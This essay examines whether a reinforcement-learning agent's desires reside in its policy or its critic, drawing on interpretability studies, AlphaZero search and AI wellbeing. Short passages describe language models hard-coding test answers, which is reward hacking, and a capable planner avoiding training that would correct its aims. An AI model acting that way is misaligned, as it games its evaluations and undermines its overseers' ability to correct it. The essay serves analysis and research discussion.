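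The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time using only three distances, which were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, which is odd because the agent can't cross walls. They conclude that the agent has more than one goal and that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it.

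They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations, laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, high activations appeared wherever the cheese was.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations in 200 mazes with activations from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The second figure would be zero if the channels affected the choice only through the cheese's location, so they must carry other information too.

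Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations could also redirect the agent. Setting one activation in channel 55 to a high value often made the agent walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

This control was only partial. The researchers measured it by the average probability (a geometric mean) that the policy gave to each step of the direct route to the chosen square. In small mazes without cheese, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step had these probabilities, the agent would walk a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1 percent and 3 percent of the time, respectively. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from its usual path to the corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other, undiscovered ways of tracking cheese. The researchers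 call the representation redundant and distributed because many channels carry much the same information and even all 11 together account for only part of the agent's pursuit of cheese.

### Tracking, steering and evaluating

Editing channel 55 affects the agent much as a false belief about the cheese's location would, which is a reason to doubt that the channel contains a desire for cheese. Similarly, if someone moved the pin for a tea shop on Nora's map, she would walk to the wrong street but still want tea as much as before.

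Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference that the cheese makes to the layer's activations, then subtracted this "cheese vector" from them. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, and often behaved as if there were none. Adding the vector instead, which doubled the difference, didn't make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. That would be surprising if the vector represented how much the agent wanted cheese, but less so if it represented only that cheese was present.

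We therefore need to distinguish three things a feature might do. It tracks a target if its activity varies with what or where the target is. It steers behavior if changing it changes what the agent heads for. It evaluates something if its activity reflects how good or bad that thing is for the agent, and would change if the thing became worse but otherwise stayed the same. Researchers can show tracking by recording activity, but they need an intervention to show steering and something like the outcome devaluation test to show evaluation.

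The cheese channels track the cheese and, within limits, steer the agent. It is unknown whether they also represent its value, because cheese brought the same reward throughout training and the experiments therefore cannot separate the cheese's value from its presence.

### Planning without a built-in world model

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays the game without a separate world model. The agent's network keeps a grid of activations that matches the board and runs three rounds of calculation before each move.

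The researchers used linear probes, simple formulas for reading information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did much better than probes that received only the state of the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predictions became more accurate during the extra computation.

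To test whether these plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long route. They edited the agent's activations to represent the long route as planned and the short route as unused.

| Choice of route | Agent solved the level the long way | The same with vectors from untrained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent walks | 90–99% | 28–34% |
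| Where it pushes a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Since the agent still got the boxes onto the targets, the edits changed its route but not its goal. They seem to have steered something closer to an intention about how to do something than to a desire.

Bush and colleagues also think the agent evaluates its plans. In some levels, the decoded route first took an impossible shortcut and then changed to a longer path that worked. This evidence is weaker because it comes from individual examples rather than an experiment.

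*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar agent had a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later worked out much of how the same network makes the plan. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned moves. For example, a high activation at a square in one of the "right" channels means the agent will push a box to the right from that square.

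When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

The network plans from both ends, marking possible first pushes beside the boxes and possible last pushes beside the targets, then extending these marks square by square until they meet. The weights that extend them encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for a box remain, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

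Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in these channels to action values, because the activations favor routes that reach a target and count against routes that hit a wall. Unlike action values, however, the activations don't reflect the reward lost on longer routes. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a route with six extra steps earns 0.6 less. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the activations marking it meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

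It is also unclear whether a high activation for "right" represents pushing right as good or instructs the agent to do it. According to the abstract of Butlin's *Directive Content* (2020) on PhilPeople, we don't know what makes a representation an evaluation rather than an instruction. If the activations are instructions, the network may plan without evaluating anything.

### Forecasts of success in language models

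A language model is also a policy, since it gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. There is a mathematical reason to expect a good policy to contain some information about value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, cite a result from an idealized form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, in which the best policy satisfies

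log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here τ (tau) sets how random the choices are. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the agent can move right, which is worth 0.9, or left, which is worth 0.8. The probability of moving right is then 0.73, and it would be the same if the moves were worth 10 and 9.9. The probabilities therefore depend on how much better one action is than the other, not on how good either is. A policy network that also represents how well the agent is doing must do so elsewhere in the network.

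Xu and colleagues looked for such an estimate in models solving math problems. They trained a small critic to predict from a model's activations whether it would reach the right answer, then removed the critic's least important inputs. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction, and the researchers call these "value neurons". In one model, switching off the top 1 percent in a single layer lowered accuracy from 75.2 percent to 20.3 percent, averaged over the four layers tested. Switching off random neurons lowered it only to 74.6 percent. Switching off the value neurons had little effect on recall of facts, which the researchers tested in only one layer.

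Other neurons predicted a temporal-difference error for each paragraph of the model's reasoning. In one test, three models each wrote four versions of the next step, and a program kept the version with the highest score from these "dopamine neurons". Average accuracy was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent when the program chose at random. Because the program made the choice, the test shows that the models contain useful information about their progress, but not that they use it to decide what to write.

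The results from switching off neurons are also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues warn that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on different data might identify different value neurons. Even without these problems, making a model fail isn't the same as steering it towards something else. Like a critic, the value neurons seem to forecast success, and they resemble beliefs for the same reasons a critic does.

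An earlier study suggests that a policy may contain its own learning process. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave the language model Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They found internal features that closely matched temporal-difference errors, although the model had been trained only to predict text. Interventions on these features showed that they help the model calculate the errors and the values of actions. Llama could learn from the rewards in its prompt while its weights stayed fixed, so something like desire's role in learning may continue in a network after its training ends.

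### Preferences in language models

None of this shows which things a language model favors. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call an evaluative representation, one that encodes how favorable something is to the model in its present context. For example, a model would be evaluating ice cream if it represented it as good, not just describing it as cold.

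They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, and summarized the choices as a score for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. For new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. They call the probe's direction in activation space the preference vector.

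A probe could do well by recognizing the topic of a task, so the researchers changed the model's preferences and kept the tasks the same. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and added responses that did what was asked. Normally, the probe scored the harmless version higher by an average of 4.52. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful version higher by 1.15. Another probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of text, still favored the harmless version by 1.01, so a probe that reads the content of the conversation doesn't necessarily reverse.

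This resembles outcome devaluation, in which a food is made unpleasant to a rat, although changing the model's character is more like replacing the rat with one that has different tastes. A milder test, which used prompts such as "you adore cheese", is closer to devaluation. In that test, changes in the probe's scores closely matched changes in the model's choices.

The vector also steered Gemma's choice between two tasks. The researchers added it to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. Depending on the direction and strength of the change, the probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

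Some tests changed only one of the two tasks. When both were harmless, lowering one task's score could decide the choice, but raising it had only a small effect, perhaps because the model already valued most such tasks highly. The cheese vector's effect was similarly asymmetric, so its failure to make the maze agent keener on cheese is weaker evidence against an evaluative reading than it first seemed.

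The same methods did not steer Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a causal role. Other directions in the network also track preferences. The probe gives true and false statements different scores, so it may respond to something broader than preference, such as approval.

The vector seems to be a scale on which the model rates things for whichever character it is playing, so it doesn't represent a desire for anything in particular, either. Gilg and colleagues trained it on Gemma's choices as an ordinary assistant, but it also steered Gemma's choices when Gemma played six other characters. Increasing it made the evil character more evil. Butlin, who supervised the study, thinks such representations come more from how language models simulate characters than from reinforcement learning. If so, they may not count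 as desires under a theory that ties desire to reward-based learning.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used the model's activations on these stories to find a vector for each emotion. They also had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players.

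Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector to the words for an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity chosen over another half the time would be chosen 77 percent of the time after gaining 212 points. Across the 35 emotions tested this way, the vectors that best predicted preferences also tended to have the largest effects.

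This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the model says it prefers. It is less clear that they are evaluations, because adding "hostile" to the description of an activity might change what the model takes the activity to be. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, depending on whose emotions are relevant at that point in the text.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant and didn't find one, though the model can recover emotions from earlier in the conversation. Desires usually last longer than the emotional states they found. For example, Nora still wants to visit her sister while she is doing her taxes. But a lasting desire needn't be constantly active, and a model might have one if it reliably made the same evaluation whenever the subject came up.

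| Study | What the features track | What they steer | What they evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | The cheese | Where the agent goes, in part | Not shown |
| Bush and colleagues | The agent's future moves | The route | Possibly plans |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Targets, boxes and future moves | The next move | Possibly routes, but not their cost |
| Demircan and colleagues | Errors in predicting reward | The model's own value estimates | Actions, by expected reward |
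| Xu and colleagues | Progress towards a right answer | Not shown | The chance of success |
| Gilg and colleagues | Preferred tasks | Choices in Gemma, but not in Qwen | Tasks |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Emotions relevant to the text | Stated preferences | Possibly activities |

### One realizer or many parts of one network?

These findings strengthen the case for locating an agent's desires in its policy. Unlike the corridor policy, which looked like Radioman, the Sokoban policy represents the targets, possible routes to them and some of the effects of its moves. Deleting the critic would leave these representations intact. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic gets its estimate by counting the active squares in the plan, in which case the critic depends more on the plan than the reverse. This policy may therefore contain both the disposition and the beliefs that Smith's theory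 requires.

But different parts of the policy still do different work. In the Sokoban network, some channels locate the targets, certain weights encode the effects of moves, and other channels store the plan, with competition between them determining the agent's route. None of these parts could get a box to a target by itself. If the agent wants the boxes on the targets, this looks like distributed realization within one component rather than across several.

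The maze network's 11 channels, by contrast, carry much the same information, and editing just one can redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues call the representation distributed, but they don't mean that each part does a different job. Their result therefore gives little support to the view that several parts must work together to realize a desire.

A desire can lie in one component of an agent and still be spread over many parts of that component. If it lies in the policy, the agent should go on pursuing the same things without its critic, and if it is spread over many parts of the policy, damage to one of them may stop the agent from doing so. However, locating a desire in the policy becomes less informative as the policy takes on more jobs. If a policy contains a partial world model, estimates of success and a way of learning from rewards, then to say that the desire is in the policy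 is to say little more than that it is somewhere in the network that acts.

Gemma's preference vector is the best candidate so far for the core realizer of a preference, with the rest of the network completing the total realizer. The vector can't be the whole preference, because the same direction favors harmless tasks when the model plays one character and harmful tasks when it plays another. What the model prefers also depends on how it represents the task. We don't know whether the vector also affects what the model learns within a conversation. If changing it altered both the model's choices and what the model learned from their results, Gemma would have the kind of common cause that the corridor agent lacks.

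## When the components disagree, what does the agent want and what will it do?

Whether the policy or the critic holds an agent's desire makes little practical difference while both favor the same things. But they can favor different things, as they did when the CoinRun agents kept walking past the wall where their critic's estimate peaked. We could say that such an agent wants what its policy pursues, or that it wants what its critic values. We could also say that it has two conflicting desires, that there is no fact about which of the two things it wants, or that it wants nothing.

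People offer some guidance here. In habit, addiction and weakness of will, someone does one thing while in some sense favoring another.

### Five answers

The best argument for locating an agent's desires in its policy is that the policy determines what the agent does. Once an actor–critic agent has been trained and its weights are frozen, the critic's estimates have no effect on its choices, and it is hard to see why we should call something a desire if it could never make the agent act. A desire can go a long time without affecting behavior. The forum essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of wanting to visit Paris and never having gone. But that desire might still lead to a trip if the chance arose, whereas the frozen agent's critic can't affect its behavior in any circumstances.

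Habit is the obvious difficulty for this answer. Someone who has just moved house may drive to the old address after work without wanting to be there. How they evaluate the two houses seems a better guide to what they want than where they drive, and this is the best argument for the critic. By analogy, the CoinRun agent wants to be at the wall and moves past it out of habit. But the analogy fails because the driver's evaluation can interrupt the habit. The driver notices the mistake and turns round, whereas nothing interrupts the agent's policy when the critic's estimate drops once the agent is past the wall.

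Addiction suggests that both the policy and the critic could hold desires. A smoker who has resolved to quit and then lights a cigarette seems to want both to smoke and not to smoke. The best reason to credit the smoker with both desires is that both have effects. The craving leads the smoker to light the cigarette, and the wish to quit leads the smoker to throw away the rest of the packet. In an actor–critic agent, both components have effects only while the agent is learning, when the policy chooses actions and the critic's prediction errors change the policy.

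Weakness of will looks similar, but it involves acting against one's own judgment about what is best to do. A standard critic doesn't represent such a judgment, because it rates states, not actions. At the permeable wall, the critic's estimate for the agent's current state is high, but nothing in the agent represents staying as better than walking on. A deep Q-network does rate actions, but it takes the highest-rated one except when it explores at random. An agent with a separate policy and a critic that rates actions comes closer to weakness of will, because the policy can choose an action that the critic rates below another.

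The argument for indeterminacy is that the usual signs of desire go together in people, so our concept of desire may not settle cases where they don't. Someone who has smoked for decades might no longer enjoy it and never miss it on holiday, but still buy a packet every Friday. We might know everything about this person and still be unable to say whether they really want cigarettes. According to *AI Wellbeing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds a similar view of belief, on which a being with only some of a believer's typical dispositions is a borderline case. Indeterminacy is plausible when the signs are evenly balanced, but in the frozen CoinRun agent they aren't, because the policy controls all of its behavior and the critic none.

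Finally, the agent may want nothing. "It moves right and avoids obstacles" predicts what the agent does at the wall without mentioning a desire, and the critic's estimate is an outdated forecast. The agent's skill at avoiding obstacles doesn't refute this view, because a driver heading for the wrong house out of habit still stops for pedestrians.

The most plausible views of the frozen CoinRun agent seem to be that it wants, in a thin sense, what its policy pursues, or that it wants nothing. The case for conflicting desires is much stronger if both of the disagreeing components can affect what the agent does. So the right answer about what the agent wants may change when an engineer turns on learning or planning, even before any weights change.

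### Are preferences critic values?

Participants in an online forum on AI safety debated a proposal that human preferences are the output of a critic, a system in the brain that estimates how much reward something will lead to. The proposal covers even abstract values such as freedom. If an advanced AI system worked in the same way, its critic would be a convenient place for engineers to inspect and edit what it wanted. They might, for instance, prompt the system to think about human flourishing and then raise the critic's estimate for whatever the system was representing at that moment.

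One participant objected that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, yet they don't prefer it. They avoid heroin because of what the actor has learned over a lifetime, which someone who examined only their reward circuitry would miss. The participant added that a critic may encourage some behavior only as a step towards something better, so its ratings can include things we don't value for themselves.

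The proposal's defender replied that people usually decide against heroin by imagining the consequences, and that the critic steers this decision because it rates an addict's life very badly. The two participants agreed that the actor controls much of behavior and that the critic trained it to do so. They disagreed mainly about whether this leaves the critic in charge.

The heroin objection works best against the view that we want whatever would reward us if we got it. It is less effective against the view that our desires lie in a learned critic, because a critic needn't give a high value to something it has never encountered. Before the corridor agent finds the coin, for example, its critic gives every square a value of 0. The objection does show that we can't discover what people want now by asking what would reinforce their behavior if they tried it.

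The defender's reply is also limited to agents that imagine outcomes and evaluate them before acting. People often do this, but a standard actor–critic agent doesn't. The proposed method of editing an AI system's values has the same limitation. Raising the critic's estimate for human flourishing could change a planner's choices at once, but it would change a learning agent's choices only gradually and would not affect a frozen policy.

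### Turner's argument about reward

In the forum debate, it was easy to confuse what the critic values with reward itself. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that agents trained by methods such as PPO generally will not come to care mainly about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

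Turner's argument starts from the premise that reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose an engineer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that recognize trash and pick it up. The robot has not been rewarded for seeking the button, so training has not strengthened any tendency to seek it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may even have a reason not to press it, because rewarding itself for pressing the button would make it less interested in trash.

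Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning methods converge on the policy that collects the most reward, but Turner replies that these proofs rely on conditions real agents don't meet, such as trying every action in every situation. If people learned that way, the high reward of a drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw them there. But they may never try the drug, in which case the reward can't affect what they learn.

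The same reasoning favors looking for a standard agent's aims in the policy rather than the critic, because the critic's estimates, like the reward, affect the agent's behavior only through training. Turner limits the argument to agents trained by policy gradient methods without a world model, so it offers little evidence about agents that plan.

In a later post, *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner defends the main claim but withdraws one argument for it, that an agent couldn't learn to pursue reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. Turner also distinguishes reward-seeking from finding unintended ways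 to score well, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its tests. A model might do that without caring about the score for its own sake.

### A frozen policy

If learning is off and the agent doesn't plan, its behavior depends only on its policy, so predictions based on its critic's value estimates will be wrong whenever the critic and policy disagree. The critic can't make the agent hesitate at the wall, even if their disagreement counts as a conflict between the agent's desires.

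The view that the agent wants what its policy pursues gives the right prediction, but the prediction may be trivial if we infer the goal from the same behavior we are predicting. A fairer test is to infer the goal from some situations and predict what the agent will do in others. Before the researchers made the wall permeable, "reach the wall" and "move right" fitted the CoinRun agents' behavior about equally well, but only "move right" predicted what they did afterwards. People who think the agent wants nothing, or nothing in particular, can't predict its behavior from that view, but they can still examine the policy.

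A policy with frozen weights may still change its behavior if it has a memory. One reply in the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes a thought experiment with two networks that choose between a left and a right lever. At first only the left lever gives a reward, and training teaches both networks to choose it. The engineers then freeze the weights and move the reward to the right lever. A simple network with no input keeps choosing left. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can switch if it receives its past rewards as input and has learned that the rewarded lever sometimes changes. It might choose left about five times without reward before switching to the right.

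The recurrent network does this without a critic or any further training. The reply presents the network as a counterexample to Turner, since a training method that doesn't itself plan to get reward can produce a policy that does. To predict what the agent will do, we still need to examine the policy, but we have to see how it responds to a run of disappointing outcomes, because the two networks would look the same on a single choice.

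### Continued learning

If the agent keeps learning at the permeable wall, the critic's false expectation could eventually stop the agent from walking through, but walking through would also correct the expectation.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose, as before, that the critic's estimate is 9 just before the wall and 5 just beyond it, and that the policy moves right at the wall with probability 0.9 and otherwise waits. The episode ends without reward one step after the agent passes through the wall. There is no discounting, and the critic and policy both have a learning rate of 0.5. On the first pass, the step through the wall gives an error of −4, which lowers the estimate at the wall to 7 and the probability of moving right to 0.86. The next step gives an error of 0 − 5 = −5, which lowers the estimate beyond the wall to 2.5.

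| Passes completed | Estimate at the wall | Estimate beyond the wall | Latest error on the step through | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | None yet | 0.90 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.5 | −4 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 1.25 | −4.5 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.63 | −3.5 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 0.31 | −2.4 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.16 | −1.5 | 0.16 |

After five passes, the agent usually waits at the wall. Waiting earns no reward and leaves the agent in the same place, so the error is zero and nothing changes. By then, the critic's estimate at the wall has fallen from 9 to about 1. Someone who located the agent's desire in the critic would have predicted the waiting from the earlier, high estimate, but the agent began to wait only once the estimate was low.

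The policy's new preference for waiting comes from value estimates that the critic no longer produces. The preference may not last either. As the estimate at the wall falls, the step that brings the agent to the wall also begins to produce negative errors, and the agent becomes less likely to go there. If it finds the coin somewhere else, the reward will start to reinforce going there instead. PPO makes its changes in batches and limits their size, so the details would differ in a real CoinRun agent.

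The policy is the best guide to what a learning agent will do next, and the critic is the best guide to how its behavior will begin to change. To predict its behavior over a longer period, we also need to know where the agent will actually find reward. The view that the agent has conflicting desires fits fairly well while it is learning, because each component affects what it does. But learning revises the critic's estimates to fit the rewards the agent receives, much as a person revises a belief to fit the evidence.

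More learning isn't always an improvement from the designers' point of view. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which locates a brain-like AI system's desires in its learned value function, describes two ways they can go wrong. If the desires stop changing too early, the system may pursue the wrong goal in new conditions. If they keep changing, they may come to fit every flaw in the reward. Suppose the game mistakenly gave a reward for touching a picture of a coin on the wall. Further learning would teach the agent to stop running past real coins, but it might also teach it to touch the picture.

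An agent that can foresee how learning would change what it wants may try to avoid that learning. The essay compares this to a person who, acting on what they want now, never smokes a cigarette for fear of becoming addicted. The CoinRun agents show no sign of foreseeing the effects of their own training, but a capable planner might. We couldn't then assume that continued learning would correct its aims, because it might avoid the situations that would correct them.

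### Search at run time

When an agent searches ahead before acting, its value estimates can affect its choice immediately. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns board games by playing against itself, has a policy head and a value head on a shared trunk. Before each move, it runs a number of simulations. Each simulation follows a line of possible moves until it reaches the end of the game or a position that the search hasn't visited before. The value head evaluates the new position, and the result updates the estimates for the moves that led there. At each position along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

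Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's estimated value so far, and P, the prior, is the probability that the policy gives it. N counts the visits to all the moves from that position, n counts the visits to this move, and c sets the weight of the formula's second part. That part is large for moves that the policy favors and the search has rarely tried. After the simulations, AlphaZero chooses its actual move according to how many visits each move received.

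Suppose the policy and the values disagree about two moves, left and right. The policy gives right a probability of 0.9 and left 0.1, but right has a value of 0.4 and left has 0.6. Let c be 1, and keep the values fixed. N starts at zero, so the policy's probabilities don't affect the first choice, and left gets the first visit. Right then scores 0.4 + 0.9 × 1/1 = 1.3 and left scores 0.6 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65. Right gets the next seven visits, left gets the ninth and right the tenth.

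| Total visits | Visits to right | Right's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 100 | 41 | 41% |
| 1,000 | About 140 | 14% |
| 10,000 | About 450 | 4.5% |

The two moves have equal visit counts after about 60 visits in total. An agent that plays the most visited move would go right with a search of 10 visits and left with a search of 1,000, even though its policy and values are the same in both cases. If the values differed by 0.02 instead of 0.2, the shift would take about 100 times as many visits.

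*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains why control passes from the policy to the values. It proves that AlphaZero's distribution of visits approximates the solution to a trade-off between choosing moves with high values and staying close to the policy. The weight on staying close shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. In the example, it falls from about 0.32 after 10 visits to 0.03 after 1,000. The policy never loses all its influence. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, illustrate this with two slot machines, one that wins 60 percent of the time and one that wins 40 percent. The search keeps returning to the worse machine, though for a shrinking share of its visits.

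The policy and value head of a trained network sometimes disagree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a four-by-four version of it, and Connect Four, where they could check the network's predictions against the true result. Training rewards the policy for matching the search and the value head for predicting the result, but it doesn't require the two to agree. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero learned to play perfectly with search, yet in some positions its policy picked a winning move while its value head predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training.

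To find more such positions in the larger games, the researchers made AlphaZero repeatedly play the move it rated lowest. They found more than 10,000 endgame positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe, and more than 50,000 in Connect Four, to which AlphaZero assigned badly wrong values. They also measured how far AlphaZero's usual choices differed from those it would make by looking one move ahead with its value head. In four-by-four tic-tac-toe, this difference fell by 76 percent when AlphaZero was sometimes made to choose its training moves by value alone, which pushed the two heads toward agreement.

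That measure probably overstates the disagreement. Every opening move in ordinary tic-tac-toe leads to a draw if both sides play well, so accurate values would give all nine squares the same probability. A policy that always opened in the center would then appear to differ greatly from the values, even though they rate the center as highly as any other square. The positions where the policy chose a win and the value head predicted a loss are better evidence of conflict.

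Either the policy network or the value head may be wrong. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero's policy network played imperfectly without search, so the search had been making up for its mistakes. If the value head is wrong, a longer search may at first make the agent's choice worse by giving the false estimates more weight. A search that reaches the end of the game can correct those estimates, because the rules then determine the true result.

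A search can even settle on a move that neither the policy nor the critic favored. In a small game described by Frankston and Howard, moving left ends the game with a score of 1, while moving right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. If the policy chooses at random, moving right scores −0.5 on average, so an accurate critic for that policy would rank left above right. With about 1,000 simulations, their search method finds that the agent can choose the 2, and it gives moving right a probability of 98.4 percent. We couldn't have predicted this from the policy's preferences or the critic's estimates alone, because it also depends on the world model, which here is the rules of the game.

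This regime gives the best support for the view that an agent can have conflicting desires, because the policy and the values favour different options and both influence a single choice. People similarly tend to do what they usually do when they are in a hurry, and may choose what they think is better when they have more time. The resemblance to weakness of will is only partial, because more search moves the agent towards the option it values more, while a weak-willed smoker can think about it all evening and still smoke.

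| Regime | Component to inspect | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, no planning | The policy, including any memory | The agent does what its policy favors, whatever the critic's estimate |
| Continued learning | The policy for the next action, and the critic's errors and the available reward for later changes | The agent follows its policy at first, then turns away from steps that disappoint, while the critic's estimates also change |
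| Short search | Mainly the policy's priors | The agent usually does what its policy favors |
| Long search | The value estimates and the world model | The agent increasingly does what the search rates highest |

### Is anything left to decide?

The table doesn't include desire, and it seems right to object that engineers who know how these agents work can predict their behavior without deciding what they want. Attributing desires can even make the predictions worse, as it would for someone who concluded from the critic that the CoinRun agent wanted to stop at the wall.

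Attributing desires to an agent is more useful when we can't follow its mechanism in detail. If we know that Nora wants tea, we can predict that she will go to a café if her kettle is broken, without knowing anything about her brain. A similar summary might help with a network of billions of weights, provided that it predicts what the agent will do in situations we haven't seen. This is a reason to use whichever description predicts best in a given setting, but it doesn't show that the desire lies in one component.

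What we say about desire may also affect how we ought to treat an agent. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, discusses the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. If this theory applied to the CoinRun agent, its wellbeing would depend on which component held its desires. If an engineer made the wall solid again and the agent stopped there, that would frustrate a desire to keep moving right but satisfy a desire to be at the wall. The agent would behave the same way with either desire, so the engineer couldn't learn whether the change had helped or harmed it by watching it for longer.

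Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss a complication raised by the philosopher Chris Heathwood. We sometimes say people want something when they are merely disposed to get it, and sometimes when it really appeals to them. According to Heathwood, getting what we want makes our lives go better only when we want it in the second sense. In an example from Derek Parfit, someone takes an addictive drug every morning that causes neither pleasure nor pain. They satisfy a strong desire each day, but their life doesn't seem any better for it.

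The paper suggests that one way to draw this line in an AI system is to ask whether the disposition to act came from reasoning towards the system's basic goals. Dispositions that came from addiction or rote habit would fail this test. So would a frozen policy that merely moves right, but an agent that plans might have a desire that matters to its wellbeing. Oddly, the same AlphaZero network would have desires that matter with its search on, but not if an engineer turned the search off and left the policy to choose moves alone. It would also be hard to say how many search simulations the network would need to have such desires.

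The paper's main example is a different kind of system called a language agent, which is a language model connected to a written memory that it consults when making plans. One such agent, in a simulated town, had a written description that included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it went round inviting the other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for the agent's desire is the sentence in its memory that states this goal. The desire would be unusually localized, since an engineer could find and delete the sentence, though the sentence needs the language model to have any effect. The example also shows that an agent without a critic can have a good candidate for a desire.

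The philosophers are more cautious about simpler systems. They doubt that even an interpretationist would say that an earthworm has desires, because its behavior has simpler explanations. They also place self-driving cars much further from human beings than language agents are. The corridor agent would presumably be further away still.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the common view that none of this matters unless the system is conscious, partly because someone's life can apparently improve during dreamless sleep if something they want comes about. A defender of that view can reply that the sleeper is still capable of consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a being could have this capacity and never use it, so the reply would allow wellbeing in a life without any experience.

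If an agent must be conscious to matter morally, the relevant component may be incoming reward, which the debate about desire tends to neglect. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) tentatively connects liking with incoming reward, learning with the temporal-difference error, and wanting with the agent's inclinations to act. It suggests that learning may not be what matters most morally. On that account, even if we established that an agent's desires lay in its policy, we would still need to know whether receiving reward felt like anything to it.
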